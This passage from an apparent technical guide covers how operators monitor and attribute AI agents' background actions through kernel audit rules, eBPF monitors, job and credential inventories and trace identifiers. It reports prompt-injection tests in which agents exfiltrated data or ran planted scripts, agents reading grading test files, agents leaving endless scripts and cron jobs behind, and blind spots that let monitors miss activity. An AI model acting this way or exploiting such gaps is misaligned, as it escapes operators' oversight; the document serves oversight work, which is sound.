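The obvious fix is to remove the login ID conditions and record every program start. This may be practical on a machine that does little besides running agents. On a busy server, Grubb's objection about volume applies, and the rules also slow the system because the kernel evaluates each system-call rule for every system call that any program makes.

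A dedicated account for the agent is usually a better solution. If the harness, the scripts and the watcher all run as user 1500, the operator can replace the login ID conditions with `-F uid=1500`. The rule then works the same way whether a program starts from a terminal session, a cron job, a boot-time service or an ordinary container. Bühler and colleagues restrict their audit rules to the agent's user and its process tree. However, `sudo` changes the user ID, so the kernel would record the start of `sudo` but not the command it then runs as root. The agent's account should therefore not have permission to use `sudo`.

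### Monitoring with eBPF

An audit rule checks one event at a time against fixed conditions, so it cannot easily follow an agent through the processes it starts and their descendants as they appear. eBPF makes this tracking possible by letting an administrator load small programs into the kernel.

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) explains how eBPF monitoring works. An eBPF program attaches to a particular point in the kernel, such as the creation of a process, and runs each time the kernel reaches that point. Before the kernel loads the program, its verifier checks that the program will finish in bounded time and use memory safely, and rejects it if it cannot confirm both. An accepted program can store information between events, such as a list of processes descended from the agent, and send selected events to a program outside the kernel for analysis. Selecting events inside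 the kernel avoids copying the rest out. Loading eBPF programs requires special privileges, and the results are only as trustworthy as the kernel and the program that loads them.

Researchers have built several monitors for agents in this way. They differ mainly in how they decide that an event belongs to an agent.

### AgentSight: following the agent's descendants

Zheng and colleagues released AgentSight in August 2025. It follows the agent's descendant processes and reads the traffic between the agent and the model. This traffic is encrypted on the network, so AgentSight attaches probes to the encryption library's send and receive functions, where the text is still readable. To link a model response to later system calls, it checks whether the process making the call descends from the agent, whether the call came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the response, and whether a filename, address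 or command in the response reappears in the call. It then uses a second language model to check the combined trace for anything that looks wrong.

Zheng and colleagues tested this on three cases. In the first, an agent building a software project followed the project's instructions to a web page with a hidden prompt, then sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model identified the attack. In the second case, an agent kept repeating a web search with the same faulty arguments. In the third, six coding agents blocked one another by locking files. These cases show that the method can work, but Zheng and colleagues don't report a detection rate or the number of false alarms on ordinary work. An operator would need both before relying on the second model's judgement.

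The AgentSight paper does not discuss limitations, but some follow from the design. The file watcher descends from the agent, so AgentSight would keep its events. But if the watcher changed a file an hour after the agent started it, the change would fall far outside the time window, and the operator would need another way to find the responsible instruction, such as a trace identifier. The nightly script is a harder case because its parent is cron. A filter that passes only the agent's descendants would discard the script's events, even if the agent wrote the script.

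### Agent-Warden: following files as well

Cui and colleagues address this problem in Agent-Warden, from September 2026. It marks the agent's process and passes the mark on according to four rules:

- A new process inherits the mark of its parent.
- A marked process that writes to a file marks the file.
- A process that reads a marked file becomes marked.
- When a marked process ends, its parent becomes marked.

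Cui and colleagues write this as a row of ones and zeros, with a one for each marked process or file. After each event, the new row is τ(t+1) = τ(t) ∨ (τ(t) ⊗ C(t)), where C(t) is a table containing only the link that the event creates. Marked processes and files stay marked, and marks also spread along the new link.

In the nightly script example, only the agent has a mark at first. The script file gets the mark when the agent writes it, and the shell that cron starts that night gets the mark when it reads the file. This links the shell to the agent even though the agent's process is not among the shell's ancestors.

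In a similar test by Cui and colleagues, an agent's script wrote a temporary file and renamed it, and an unrelated monitoring script on the same machine later read it. Langfuse, which records traces from inside an application, did not link the two scripts because nobody had set up the monitoring script to report to it. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs, which covered two versions of the software on two types of processor. But the researchers designed the workload to produce a known chain, so the result shows that the rules work as intended, not how many misleading links they would produce on an ordinary machine.

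There could be many false links. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the fourth rule can mark a parent that never used its child's output. Cron looks like a bad case. When the shell that ran the agent's script ends, the mark passes up to cron, and on a literal reading of the first rule, every job that cron starts afterwards inherits it. The record would then link the agent to the backup job, the certificate renewal and everything else on the schedule.

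Agent-Warden also keeps each file's mark in memory, so a reboot erases it and a memory shortage can too. A script that the agent wrote in spring may well have lost its mark by summer. The prototype doesn't track io_uring or memory-mapped files. It doesn't track network connections either, so it could link the nightly script to the agent but not to the mail provider.

### AgentSpy: recording a run in an isolated machine

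In AgentSpy (October 2026), Bühler and colleagues give each run its own small virtual machine and record what the agent and its subprocesses do there, rather than picking out an agent's events on a shared machine. They use the audit system with Zeek for one kind of analysis and Falco, an established security monitor that can use eBPF, for the other.

The first analysis looked at how agents solved 77 benchmark tasks, with three models each running every task three times. In one run, a piece of code that the agent's log recorded as a single action connected to Crossref, a database of publications, 35 times to look up seven titles. The analysis also found problems that the benchmark's tests missed. All three runs passed in 88 combinations of task and model, but in 16 of these the researchers found activity unrelated to the task, such as contacting irrelevant services. In six of the 16, the agent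 had read the test files used for grading. Two of the researchers labelled the results independently and disagreed on only two combinations, although both worked from AgentSpy's own reports.

The second analysis covered five tasks, each run five times with a planted instruction to execute a malicious script and five times without it. The agent carried out the malicious behaviour in 18 of the 25 runs with the instruction, and AgentSpy's fixed rules detected 14 of these. There were no alerts in the 32 runs without malicious behaviour. All four misses came from the same task, in which the script added an attacker's address to the project's settings as a place to send code. This change would have caused harm later, but the agent sent no code to the address during the run, so no rule applied.

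AgentSpy can miss background work of any kind because it stops recording before it collects the results and then shuts down the virtual machine. If the agent had left a file watcher running, AgentSpy would record its start and whatever it did until recording stopped. A cron job set for 2 a.m. would never run, but the operator could still find the moment when the agent created it. That record is valuable when testing an agent before deployment, but it doesn't replace records from the machine on which the job eventually runs.

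### What the monitoring costs

All three groups report low overhead, but their measurements differ a good deal in quality.

| System | How the researchers measured it | Added running time |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSight | Three coding tasks, three runs each with and without monitoring | 0.4% to 4.9%, average 2.9% |
| Agent-Warden | A synthetic load of process and file operations, 90 rounds | 0.2% to 1.1% on a desktop processor, 3.5% on a slower ARM processor |
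| AgentSpy | Twelve tasks, ten runs each with and without monitoring | No statistically significant difference |

Agents' run times vary so much that a slowdown of a few percent from monitoring is hard to measure. When Bühler and colleagues repeated the same task, the standard deviation ranged from 7% to 85% of the median time, and in eight of the twelve comparisons the agent was faster with monitoring than without it. They calculate that confirming differences of the size they observed would take between 30 and 18,200 runs per condition. AgentSight's average, based on three runs per task, is therefore little more than a rough indication. Agent-Warden's figures are the most informative because its synthetic load involves no model and varies less, but the smallest of them, 0.2%, still has a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points.

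The volume of records is probably a bigger concern for an operator than the running time. Bühler and colleagues leave out frequent system calls that do not identify a file, program or host, partly to keep their logs manageable, and their runs lasted minutes rather than months.

### From a system call to its purpose

Even with a complete record of system calls, the operator would still have to work out whether the agent was doing what the user wanted. Zheng and colleagues point out that a system monitor cannot distinguish an agent writing a data analysis script from a compromised agent writing a malicious one. Similarly, adding a code address like the planted one is a routine step in software development, and the system calls are the same whether the user or an attacker asked for it.

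There are two ways to narrow this gap, each with a weakness. AgentSpy applies the same fixed rules to every run and produces alerts that a person can check, but it identifies only actions that are suspicious whatever their purpose, such as reading a private key. AgentSight compares the agent's actions with its instructions, so it can detect when a harmless-looking command has nothing to do with the task. But it relies on a language model to do this, and the trace the model reads may contain the same hidden prompt that misled the agent. Bühler and colleagues raise this concern about using models to judge agents' logs.

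Neither approach fully explains what the nightly script did. The kernel can record that `python3` started at 2 a.m., read a settings file and connected to the mail provider, but not that a user had asked for a reminder to late-paying customers or that the script sent it to everyone.

### Work on other machines

The kernel records only the system calls made on its own machine. When the script contacts the mail provider, the local record shows the connection but not whether the provider accepted the message or what it did with it, because those steps happen on the provider's computers.

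A computer's operating system cannot record the commands an agent runs on another machine. If a user starts a cloud session of Claude Code from a laptop, the laptop's kernel can record a connection to Anthropic, but the agent's shell commands run on the vendor's machines. If a scheduled session runs while the laptop is closed, the laptop does not record even a connection. No audit rule or eBPF program on the laptop can record those commands, and customers normally cannot install their own in the vendor's kernel. The operator depends on what the vendor chooses to export and on records from the services the agent contacted, or from a gateway if the traffic passes through one.

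Outside records are also useful for work on the operator's own machine. An agent with root access could change the audit rules. The operator can lock the rules until the next reboot, but Grubb (2013), in *Question on the unset user in audit*, noted that Linux is not designed to guard against a malicious administrator. He wrote that a system may at some point be so badly compromised that its own records no longer show the problem, and the operator has to look for suspicious behaviour from outside.

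## Building an inventory of schedules, processes and credentials

Kernel records describe programs that have already run. An operator also needs to know what will run later, some of which an agent may have set up. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of how easily this happens. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make six OpenClaw agents misbehave. Each agent ran continuously on its own virtual machine, with email, Discord, persistent storage and unrestricted shell access.

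### Two endless scripts and a polling job

In the fourth case study, the researchers tried to get agents stuck in a loop. All the requests came from someone who did not own the agents.

The researcher first asked an agent called Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed, but Ash stopped after about three minutes. The researcher then asked Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and to monitor that same file, so that every check would change it. Ash started two background shell scripts that looped endlessly, one to update the file and one to monitor it, and announced "Setup Complete!" When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash listed "Hard to manage/kill later" among the problems, but it left both scripts running and offered to build a more scalable version.

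In the third attempt, Ash contacted a second agent, Flux, to compare notes. Flux mistook its own messages for those of another copy of itself. The exchange ended after about six minutes. Finally, the researcher told both agents to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. They did so for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Flux also created a cron job with no end date to check for new messages from Ash.

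The conversation used few tokens, under 7,000 a day. The scripts and the cron job are more worrying because they stayed on the owner's server after the agents had reported success.

But all of these jobs followed from a request. Shapira and colleagues were surprised that their agents very rarely scheduled tasks on their own initiative and usually asked for detailed instructions, even when told to act autonomously. Scheduled tasks also often failed to run because of bugs. An OpenClaw upgrade on 10 February fixed some of these bugs, but the researchers still saw no unprompted scheduling afterwards. The study therefore shows that an agent can turn a passing request into a permanent job, but it doesn't show that agents accumulate schedules by themselves. Ash and Flux both ran on Kimi K2.5, so other models may behave differently.

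The researchers designed this case study after a false alarm. An owner had seen two agents replying to each other, panicked and taken one of them down. The owner could see the activity but did not know that a user was prompting the agents every few messages.

### What an inventory contains

An inventory is a list of everything able to act on the operator's systems. A log lists what did act. The nightly email script belongs in the inventory as soon as someone adds it to a cron table, although no log can have an entry for it until it first runs. Each inventory entry needs six fields besides the program's name:

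| Field | Entry for the nightly email script |
|---|---|
| Owner | A named employee in customer service |
| Purpose | Remind customers about late payments |
| Trigger | User 1001's cron table, every day at 2 a.m. |
| Credentials | The company's mail provider key, shared with the chat agent |
| Log destination | None |
| End date | 31 December 2026 |

The owner should be a person who can decide whether the job is still needed, even if an agent wrote the script. An operator who fills in the log destination for every program will find missing logs without waiting for a customer to complain.

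Some products offer a list of agents that summarizes a log. GitLab, which hosts code for software teams, has a beta dashboard showing which agents ran in the past seven or 30 days, who used them and which projects they touched. The dashboard helps with reviewing recent work but can't replace an inventory, because an agent that runs once a quarter would usually be absent. Outside agents such as Claude Code and Codex appear only after someone installs extra software to report their sessions.

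### Searching the machine

The first search covers the machine's own schedules and processes. These are the main commands:

| What to list | Linux | macOS | Windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurring schedules | `crontab -l`, `systemctl list-timers --all` | `crontab -l`, `launchctl list` | `Get-ScheduledTask` |
| One-off jobs | `atq` | `atq` | `Get-ScheduledTask` |
| Services | `systemctl list-units --type=service` | `launchctl list` | `Get-Service` |
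| Processes and their parents | `ps -eo pid,ppid,user,lstart,args` | `ps -axo pid,ppid,user,lstart,command` | `Get-CimInstance Win32_Process` |

**Cron tables.** `crontab -l` prints only the current user's table, so an administrator has to run it for every account. Baeldung, a programming tutorial site, has a script that does this. For the system's own jobs, the manual page *cron(8)* for cronie, a widely used version of cron, lists `/etc/crontab`, the directory `/etc/cron.d/` and `/etc/anacrontab`, which normally handles daily, weekly and monthly jobs. Cronie keeps users' tables in `/var/spool/cron/`, whereas Debian's *CRON(8)* gives `/var/spool/cron/crontabs/`. Entries marked `@reboot` are easy to overlook because they have no time of day. They run once when the machine starts, but they may launch a process that runs for months.

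The `at` command schedules a one-off job. `atq` lists the queue, and `at -c` followed by a job's number prints its commands. A job leaves the queue when it runs, but it can schedule another run of itself, so a script can repeat every night without appearing in any cron table.

On most Linux systems, a program called systemd manages services and can start them at set times. According to Linux Audit, the ACTIVATES column in the output of `systemctl list-timers` shows the service that each timer starts, and `systemctl cat` prints a timer's definition. Each user can also have timers, which are listed separately with `systemctl --user list-timers --all`. ArchWiki's *Systemd/Timers* explains that these run only while the user is logged in, unless a setting called lingering is enabled. The directory `/var/lib/systemd/linger` has a file for each user with lingering enabled.

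**Running processes.** This search finds the file watcher, which has no schedule, and would have found Ash's two scripts. The parent column can be misleading, though. If the shell that started the watcher has exited, Linux shows the watcher's new parent instead. In that case, the operator can learn more by comparing the start time and full command with the harness's log. Windows keeps the original parent's process ID but may reuse it for another program, so a listed parent that started after its child is a false match.

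On a Mac, `launchctl list` shows both services and scheduled jobs, but not when a job will run. To find that, the operator has to read the definition files in the `LaunchAgents` and `LaunchDaemons` folders. The operator also has to run the command once as the user and once as the administrator, because the two lists differ.

### Searching beyond the machine

**Containers and clusters.** `docker ps` lists the running containers on a machine. A container can have its own cron table, which the host's `crontab` command does not read, so the operator has to repeat the search inside each one. Kubernetes manages containers across many machines, and `kubectl get cronjobs --all-namespaces` lists the scheduled jobs on a Kubernetes cluster.

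Agents can be harder to find when they run inside a virtual machine. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested ways of finding unapproved agents on a Windows laptop. One test agent ran inside WSL 2, a Windows feature that runs Linux in a virtual machine. All four detectors missed it because the host's lists of processes and connections did not include it.

**Build systems.** Services that compile and test code can also run it on a schedule. GitHub Actions, for example, reads the schedule from a file under `.github/workflows`, so an agent that can commit code may be able to add a recurring job without server access. The operator should search those files in every repository for `schedule:`.

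Amazon and Google each sell a cloud scheduler, a service that starts jobs at set times. `aws scheduler list-schedules` and `gcloud scheduler jobs list` print the schedules, but only for one account or project and one region at a time, so a job in a region the company doesn't normally use is easy to miss.

**The agent's own scheduler.** OpenClaw keeps its job definitions separate from the machine's cron tables. Claude Code's scheduled tasks can be in the current session, the desktop app or the cloud. A user can ask Claude to list the current session's tasks, which it does with the `CronList` tool. Session and desktop tasks run on the user's machine, while cloud tasks run on Anthropic's machines. Another program or a GitHub event can also trigger cloud tasks.

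Closing a session doesn't necessarily remove its tasks. Anthropic says Claude Code restores most unexpired tasks when the user resumes the session. Another coding agent, Qoder, saves some tasks to `.qoder/scheduled_tasks.json` in the project folder and keeps others only in memory, where a disk search won't find them.

An agent can also take on recurring work without a new schedule. OpenClaw's heartbeat turns follow a checklist in `HEARTBEAT.md`, which the agent can edit. If it adds "reply to new emails" to the checklist, the schedule stays the same but every heartbeat turn may now send messages. The inventory should therefore include such files, preferably with a saved copy of each, so the operator can spot changes at the next search.

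The operator should list the places the search could not reach. Canale and Soulis built their detector to report gaps such as missing administrator rights, so that nobody would take an empty result as proof that no agent was present.

### Why snapshots miss short jobs

A process list shows only the processes running when it is taken. The nightly script runs for three seconds, so a list taken at a random moment of the day has a 3 in 86,400, or about 1 in 29,000, chance of including it. Listing processes once a minute raises the chance to 3 in 60, or 5% a night, if the timing is random.

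Regular timing can make this worse. If cron starts the script at exactly 2:00:00 and the search runs at five seconds past every minute, the search will miss it every night. Canale and Soulis had this problem with an agent that contacted a model every ten seconds and closed the connection five seconds later. In their main tests, the last of three scans always came about 26 seconds after the agent started, about when it closed a connection, so a difference of less than a second determined whether the detector found the agent.

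They then scanned the same agent 40 times at random intervals. Its connection was open during 18 scans, and the detector reported it in 15, or 38% of all scans. A second agent ran for five seconds and exited before the scan, so the detector missed it. Both agents were synthetic and ran on one laptop, and the 38% depends on how often the first agent opened its connection. In normal use, the detector scans once an hour.

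A Linux audit rule on `execve` catches short-lived processes by recording each start as it happens. The tool osquery, which presents a machine's state as database tables, can do the same in near real time on Linux and macOS, but it needs extra configuration.

Operators can detect a scheduled job earlier, when someone creates its schedule. An event logged at that point can reach them before the job sends its first email. Windows can produce event 4698 every time a program or user creates a scheduled task, according to Microsoft's *4698(S): A scheduled task was created*. Elastic, a maker of security software, points out that this works only if the administrator has turned on the setting "Audit Other Object Access Events".

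The event also needs to identify the command the task runs. In *Monitoring Windows task scheduler to detect attack persistence*, the open-source security monitor Wazuh uses a different Windows event, which gives only the new task's name. Wazuh therefore runs a script that looks up the task with `Get-ScheduledTask` and adds its command to the alert. It also suppresses alerts triggered by the Windows update service, which constantly creates and deletes tasks.

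On Linux, an audit rule can record changes to users' cron tables:

`-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -F dir=/var/spool/cron -F perm=wa -k new_schedule`

This rule has no condition on the login ID, so it also covers agents that run as services. The operator needs similar rules for `/etc/cron.d` and the directories where systemd keeps its timers, including `/run/systemd/transient`, because `systemd-run` can create a temporary timer that never appears under `/etc`.

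Such rules detect new or altered schedules, but not changes to the script that an existing schedule runs. If an agent edits `send_mail.py` to include a second group of customers, the cron table stays the same.

### Starting from the credentials

The searches so far cover only the places an operator thinks to check, so they will miss a job on a forgotten server or in an employee's personal cloud account. Such a job still needs a key to send email through the company's provider or change a customer record. For a second search, the operator therefore gets a list of valid keys from each service and checks which program last used each one.

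In Amazon Web Services (AWS), the command `aws iam get-access-key-last-used` shows when an access key was last used, and with which service and region, according to AWS's *get-access-key-last-used*. The output does not include the program that used the key. To narrow that down, the operator can search for the key in the event history of CloudTrail, AWS's record of account activity. The events normally include the network address and client software behind each request.

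According to AWS, that history covers only 90 days, so it can miss a job that runs once a quarter. It also leaves out routine reads and writes in Amazon's S3 file storage, so a key could have a last-used date of yesterday but no matching event. If the region for an existing key is "N/A", the key may not have been used since tracking began in April 2015, according to AWS's *AccessKeyLastUsed*. Such a key is a good candidate for removal.

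Shared keys are the main weakness of this search. The chat agent and the nightly script use the same mail key, and a last-used date records only the most recent request. At 8 a.m., the provider might show that the key was last used at 2 a.m., while the main log has no email since the previous afternoon, which reveals another sender. If the chat agent then sends an email at 9 a.m., the last-used time changes to match the log, and the evidence of the other sender is lost.

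The operator can find programs missing from the inventory by giving each listed program its own new key and then watching for requests that still use the old one. Disabling the old key immediately would also expose missing programs, but it might stop customer emails that somebody needs.

### Comparing the declared and observed lists

Suppose the operator of the four-program system runs these searches at 8 a.m., with a chat session open but no emails sent yet that day. The declared list, which the operator keeps by hand, contains the chat agent, the web request handler and a weekly report whose cron job a colleague deleted in spring. The web request handler has its own key for the customer database.

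| Program | On the declared list | Found among schedules and services | Found among processes | Found through credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat session | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, through the mail key |
| Nightly email script | No | Yes, in a cron table | No | Yes, through the 2 a.m. use of the mail key |
| File watcher | No | No | Yes | No, it uses no key |
| Web request handler | Yes | Yes, as a service | Yes | Yes, through the database key |
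| Weekly report | Yes | No | No | An old key, last used in spring |

No single search finds all four working programs. The watcher appears only in the process list because it changes local files and needs neither a schedule nor a key. The email script had finished six hours earlier, so it isn't in the process list, but the schedule and credential searches both find it. If the script had run on someone else's server, only the credential search would have found it.

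The weekly report has the opposite mismatch. The job is gone, but its key still works, and anyone with a copy can use it. The operator should revoke the key and then remove the entry.

An unlisted program needs an owner before anyone decides whether to stop it. *AI Trust OS* (2026) describes software that regularly compares the systems that send traces with a registry of approved ones. When it finds an unknown system, it creates an entry marked as pending review and asks an administrator to assign an owner. It also records every search, including those that find nothing new. This is a sensible way to handle unknown programs, but it only finds those that send traces. In the four-program example, it would miss the email script and the watcher unless someone had already set them up to do so.

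### End dates

Many background jobs outlast their purpose because nobody decides to stop them. Ashita Orbis' *The Container That Forgot to Stop* is one operator's account of an agent in a container on an office laptop. The agent stopped working when its subscription to the model expired, but a cron job kept running every ten minutes. Two days later, the operator found a status file that still read "PROGRESS CONTINUOUS".

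Several agent schedulers now set an end date by default. In Claude Code, a recurring task within a session expires after seven days, when it runs one last time and deletes itself, which Anthropic says "bounds how long a forgotten loop can run". Qoder also has a seven-day limit. summon-claude's *Cron & Tasks* sets a 24-hour limit and allows an agent at most ten jobs per session. But Anthropic directs users who need a longer-lasting schedule to cloud or desktop tasks, so the jobs most likely to keep running after they're no longer needed may have no automatic end date.

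Ordinary cron has no expiry either, but the operator can add a date check to the job's line:

`0 2 * * * [ $(date +\%Y\%m\%d) -le 20261231 ] && python3 /opt/jobs/send_mail.py`

Cron will still start a shell every night after 31 December, but the shell will not run the script. A process with no schedule, such as the file watcher, can be started with `timeout 7d`, which stops it after a week. This would have stopped both of Ash's endless scripts.

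Canale and Soulis offer a simple model of why removal matters. They consider the number of unapproved tools in an organisation, including scripts and automations that agents create:

X(t+1) = (1 − δ + σφ) X(t) + ρA(t)

X(t) is the number of tools in month t, and δ is the share that disappears each month. φ is the share of tools that are themselves agents, and each of these creates new tools at a monthly rate σ. A(t) is the number of employees who use unapproved agents, and each creates ρ tools a month. If σφ is greater than δ, the total grows exponentially. In the example values, σφ is 10% a month. If δ is 5%, the total eventually grows by about 5% a month. If δ is 15%, it levels off at ten tools per employee.

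Canale and Soulis chose these values for illustration and know of no measurement of σ. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* rarely scheduled anything unprompted, which suggests σ was low for them. But even without exponential growth, the total depends heavily on how quickly old jobs disappear.

They also argue that an operator has to find a tool before deliberately removing it. Jobs with an end date are an exception, because they stop whether or not anyone has found them. Useful jobs stop too, so the owner should get a reminder before the date. For a job such as a nightly backup, the operator also needs an alert if a run is missing.

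## Linking a background action to its cause

The owner named in an inventory can decide whether the nightly email script should keep running. But if a customer complains and asks why they received a particular email, the operator has to trace it back through five links to the person who gave the instruction.

| Link | Where the operator can look | What can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Email to process | The mail provider's log | Several programs use the same key |
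| Process to job | Kernel records and the cron table | Many jobs run under one account and appear as `python3` |
| Job to agent run | The transcript of the run that added the cron line | The cron table holds a schedule and a command, not their origin |
| Agent run to instruction | The same transcript | The harness has deleted it |
| Instruction to person | The chat product's login records | Colleagues share an account |

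If a background job sends an email and nothing links the job to an agent run, the operator knows which script sent the email but not whether an agent or an employee set up the job.

### Shared accounts, borrowed tokens and late starts

Programs often share a key or a service account (an account for software rather than a person), as the chat agent and the email script do. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that such keys do not prove identity, because any person or program with a copy can use them.

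Agents also use users' tokens, the credentials a service issues after a user logs in or gives permission. *Closing the Audit Gap in Human-to-Agent Delegation*, from the login software vendor Auth0, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise sales data held in Salesforce. The agent calls Salesforce with the user's stored token, and the resulting log can look like ordinary access by that user.

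Logging an agent's action under a user's name can be worse than logging it under a shared account. An operator who sees only a shared mail key knows that the sender is uncertain, but one who sees a user's name has little reason to doubt that the user acted. An employee might then have to explain a data export that an agent carried out while they were asleep.

Anthropic offers a software kit for building agents on top of Claude Code. By default, the kit's records identify the credential that the application uses to call Anthropic, so if one application serves a thousand customers, all their actions are recorded under the same identity. The developer has to attach the customer's identity to each call.

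Delay can also make the cause harder to find. A user may ask for the email script and hear no complaint until three weeks later. By then, the harness may have deleted the conversation in which the user requested it.

### How a trace identifier travels

A trace can preserve these links if each program passes an identifier to the next one. Each span has its own ID and records its parent's. W3C Trace Context, a web standard, puts the necessary values in one line of text called `traceparent`. Equinix's *otel cli* gives this example:

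`00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01`

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `00` | Version of the format |
| `0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c` | Trace ID, the same for every step in the trace |
| `b7ad6b7169203331` | ID of the step that is making the call |
| `01` | The caller is recording this trace |

When one program calls another over the web, it sends this line as a header with the request. The receiving program creates a new span with the same trace ID and records the caller's span ID as the new span's parent. If it then calls another service, it replaces the third part of the line with its own span ID. For tool calls over MCP, programs can put the line in a metadata field, as Google Cloud's *Investigate MCP calls using Trace* explains.

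A script started on the same machine can receive the trace context through environment variables instead of a web header. Environment variables are named pieces of text that a process normally copies to its children. OpenTelemetry's *Environment Variables as Context Propagation Carriers* specifies how to use them for this. The parent process copies its environment, adds the trace context to the copy as `TRACEPARENT` and starts the script with that copy. The script reads the value when it starts.

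In November 2026, this specification was a release candidate, one stage short of stable, and OpenTelemetry listed implementations in seven programming languages. The specification forbids these libraries from starting processes, so the developer's own code has to pass the modified environment to the child process.

### Which coding agents pass it on

According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, Claude Code passes the value to shell commands only while tracing is on. Every Bash or PowerShell command then receives a `TRACEPARENT` variable that identifies the tool execution that started it. Tracing is a beta feature and is off by default. Claude Code also stops passing the variable if an organisation routes its model requests through a custom proxy, unless someone sets `CLAUDE_CODE_PROPAGATE_TRACEPARENT=1`. An organisation that installed such a proxy to monitor its agents could therefore lose the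 link to the agents' shell commands.

The child process can identify the trace it belongs to, but it doesn't receive Claude Code's export settings, so the operator has to separately configure where it sends its own spans.

When a script runs Claude Code non-interactively with `claude -p`, Claude Code reads the trace identifier from the `TRACEPARENT` environment variable, and the agent's work appears under the script's trace. Interactive sessions ignore the variable because a value left over from a build system or container could place them under an unrelated trace. OpenAI's developers dealt with a similar problem in Codex by removing code that let a leftover value override the parent given with a request.

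Support elsewhere is uneven. GitHub's *Built-in telemetry support* describes passing trace context between an application and the Copilot command-line agent as an advanced feature that most users don't need. According to GitLab's *W3C Trace Context (TRACEPARENT) Propagation to CI Jobs*, a plan to add the feature, build jobs receive no `TRACEPARENT`. GitLab also gives each pipeline (a set of build jobs) a random trace ID, so a pipeline looks unrelated to the one that started it. If an agent's work continues in such a pipeline, the operator has to connect the pipeline to the agent's earlier work by other means.

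Even when programs share an identifier, they may use different names for the same field. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are meant to standardise these names, such as `gen_ai.request.model` for the model requested. *Taming Uncertainty via Automation* (Moshkovich and Zeltyn, 2025) found no widely adopted conventions for tracing agents, and *Towards an Agent Operating System* (Steinder and Franke, 2026) still described the work as an extension in progress.

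Claude Code's traces use OpenTelemetry's standard field name for the model, but the fields most useful for attribution, `agent_id` and `parent_agent_id`, are Anthropic's own. The traces also record the vendor under `gen_ai.system`, which OpenTelemetry replaced with `gen_ai.provider.name` in 2025. An operator with agents from several vendors should choose one set of names for jobs, agents and owners and translate each vendor's fields into it.

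### The file watcher's log entry

Suppose the file watcher keeps a simple log of its own. One of its 35 changes might look like this:

`15:42:10 wrote /srv/reports/october.csv`

The operator then turns on tracing, changes the watcher to add its `TRACEPARENT` to every entry, and has the agent supply a job name, an agent name and a user when it starts the watcher. The same change now produces this entry:

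`15:42:10 wrote /srv/reports/october.csv job=report-watcher agent=office-agent for=user1001 traceparent=00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01`

The operator can search the stored traces for `b7ad6b7169203331` and find the tool execution that started the watcher. In Claude Code, that execution belongs to a tool call, which belongs to a user's turn. The operator can therefore trace the changed file back to the user's instruction, even though the harness was not involved in the change.

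An operator who traces a background action to the turn that caused it may find little to read there, because Claude Code by default redacts the user's prompt and the details of the shell command from its traces. The operator would still see when the turn took place, which session it belonged to and how many characters the prompt had. Administrators can include the text, but then the trace store will also contain anything confidential that users type.

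A line of text is enough for a search, so the watcher doesn't have to create spans. To make the file changes appear in the trace itself, the operator can use a tool such as Equinix's otel-cli, which can run a shell command as a span. It reads `TRACEPARENT` automatically and can insert the value into an outgoing web request.

However, the watcher reads the value only when it starts. If a user asks the agent on Thursday to point the watcher at another folder, and the agent does so by editing a settings file, the watcher's entries will still lead to Monday's command. Restarting the watcher from the agent's shell after the change would give it a new value.

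### Why cron loses the identifier

The nightly script can't inherit the value this way. The shell command the agent runs to add a line to the cron table has a `TRACEPARENT`, but that command soon ends. Cron starts the script at 2 a.m., and it has been running since the machine booted and never had the agent's variables. It also gives each job a small, fresh environment with basics such as the home directory and the shell, and does not load the user's login settings.

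The identifier therefore has to be part of the job. In a cron table, the agent can put it before the command:

`0 2 * * * JOB_ID=late-reminders ORIGIN=00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01 python3 /opt/jobs/send_mail.py`

Each night, the shell that cron starts passes both values to the script. `ORIGIN` is an arbitrary name, so the script needs a few lines of code to read it. For a systemd timer, the values go in the definition of the service it starts.

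### Parents and links

If the cron line used the name `TRACEPARENT` instead, a script with standard tracing code could treat every night's run as a child of the step that created the job. OpenTelemetry also has span links, which refer to another span without making it the parent. A span can have only one parent but any number of links.

A parent span suits delayed work that has one request and one result. In Claude Code, an administrator's script can postpone a tool call, and Claude Code then saves the trace context of that turn. When the user resumes the session and the call runs, its spans join the earlier turn's trace, so a reader can see the request, the wait and the result together.

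A job that runs every night for a year fits this badly. Each run would produce 31 spans, one for the script and one for each of its 30 emails, so the trace would grow to 11,315 spans over 365 nights. The last part of the identifier could cause a bigger problem, because OpenTelemetry follows the parent's decision about recording by default. If the system did not record the trace in which the agent created the job, the stored value would end in `00`, and the script's tracing code would record nothing all year.

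Each night's run should therefore start its own trace and link to the step that created the job. The operator can then use the job ID to list all the runs and follow the link from any run back to that step.

But few operators keep traces for a year, so by spring the link may point to a trace that has been deleted. The operator should copy the instruction, its date and the name of the person who gave it into the job's inventory entry, and keep them there for as long as anyone might ask about the job's effects.

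### Credentials for the job and the person

Trace identifiers work only if programs report them. A separate credential can identify a program even when it logs nothing, because the service that receives the request checks the credential. If the email script has its own mail key, the mail provider's log can show which emails came from the script and which came from the chat agent. NIST recommends that agents have their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the user or system that operates them.

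A separate key identifies the job but not the person it acts for. A delegated token can name both. Under OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, an internet standard from 2020, a program can exchange a user's token for one with these fields:

`{"sub": "user1001", "act": {"sub": "late-reminders"}}`

The token's outer `sub` identifies the user, and `act` identifies the program acting for them. A service that logs both can show that the reminder job sent an email at 2 a.m. for user 1001, and that the user didn't send it themselves. If an agent gave the job its authority, the token can list the agent as an earlier actor inside `act`. Under the standard, earlier actors are for information only, and services base access decisions on the user and the current actor.

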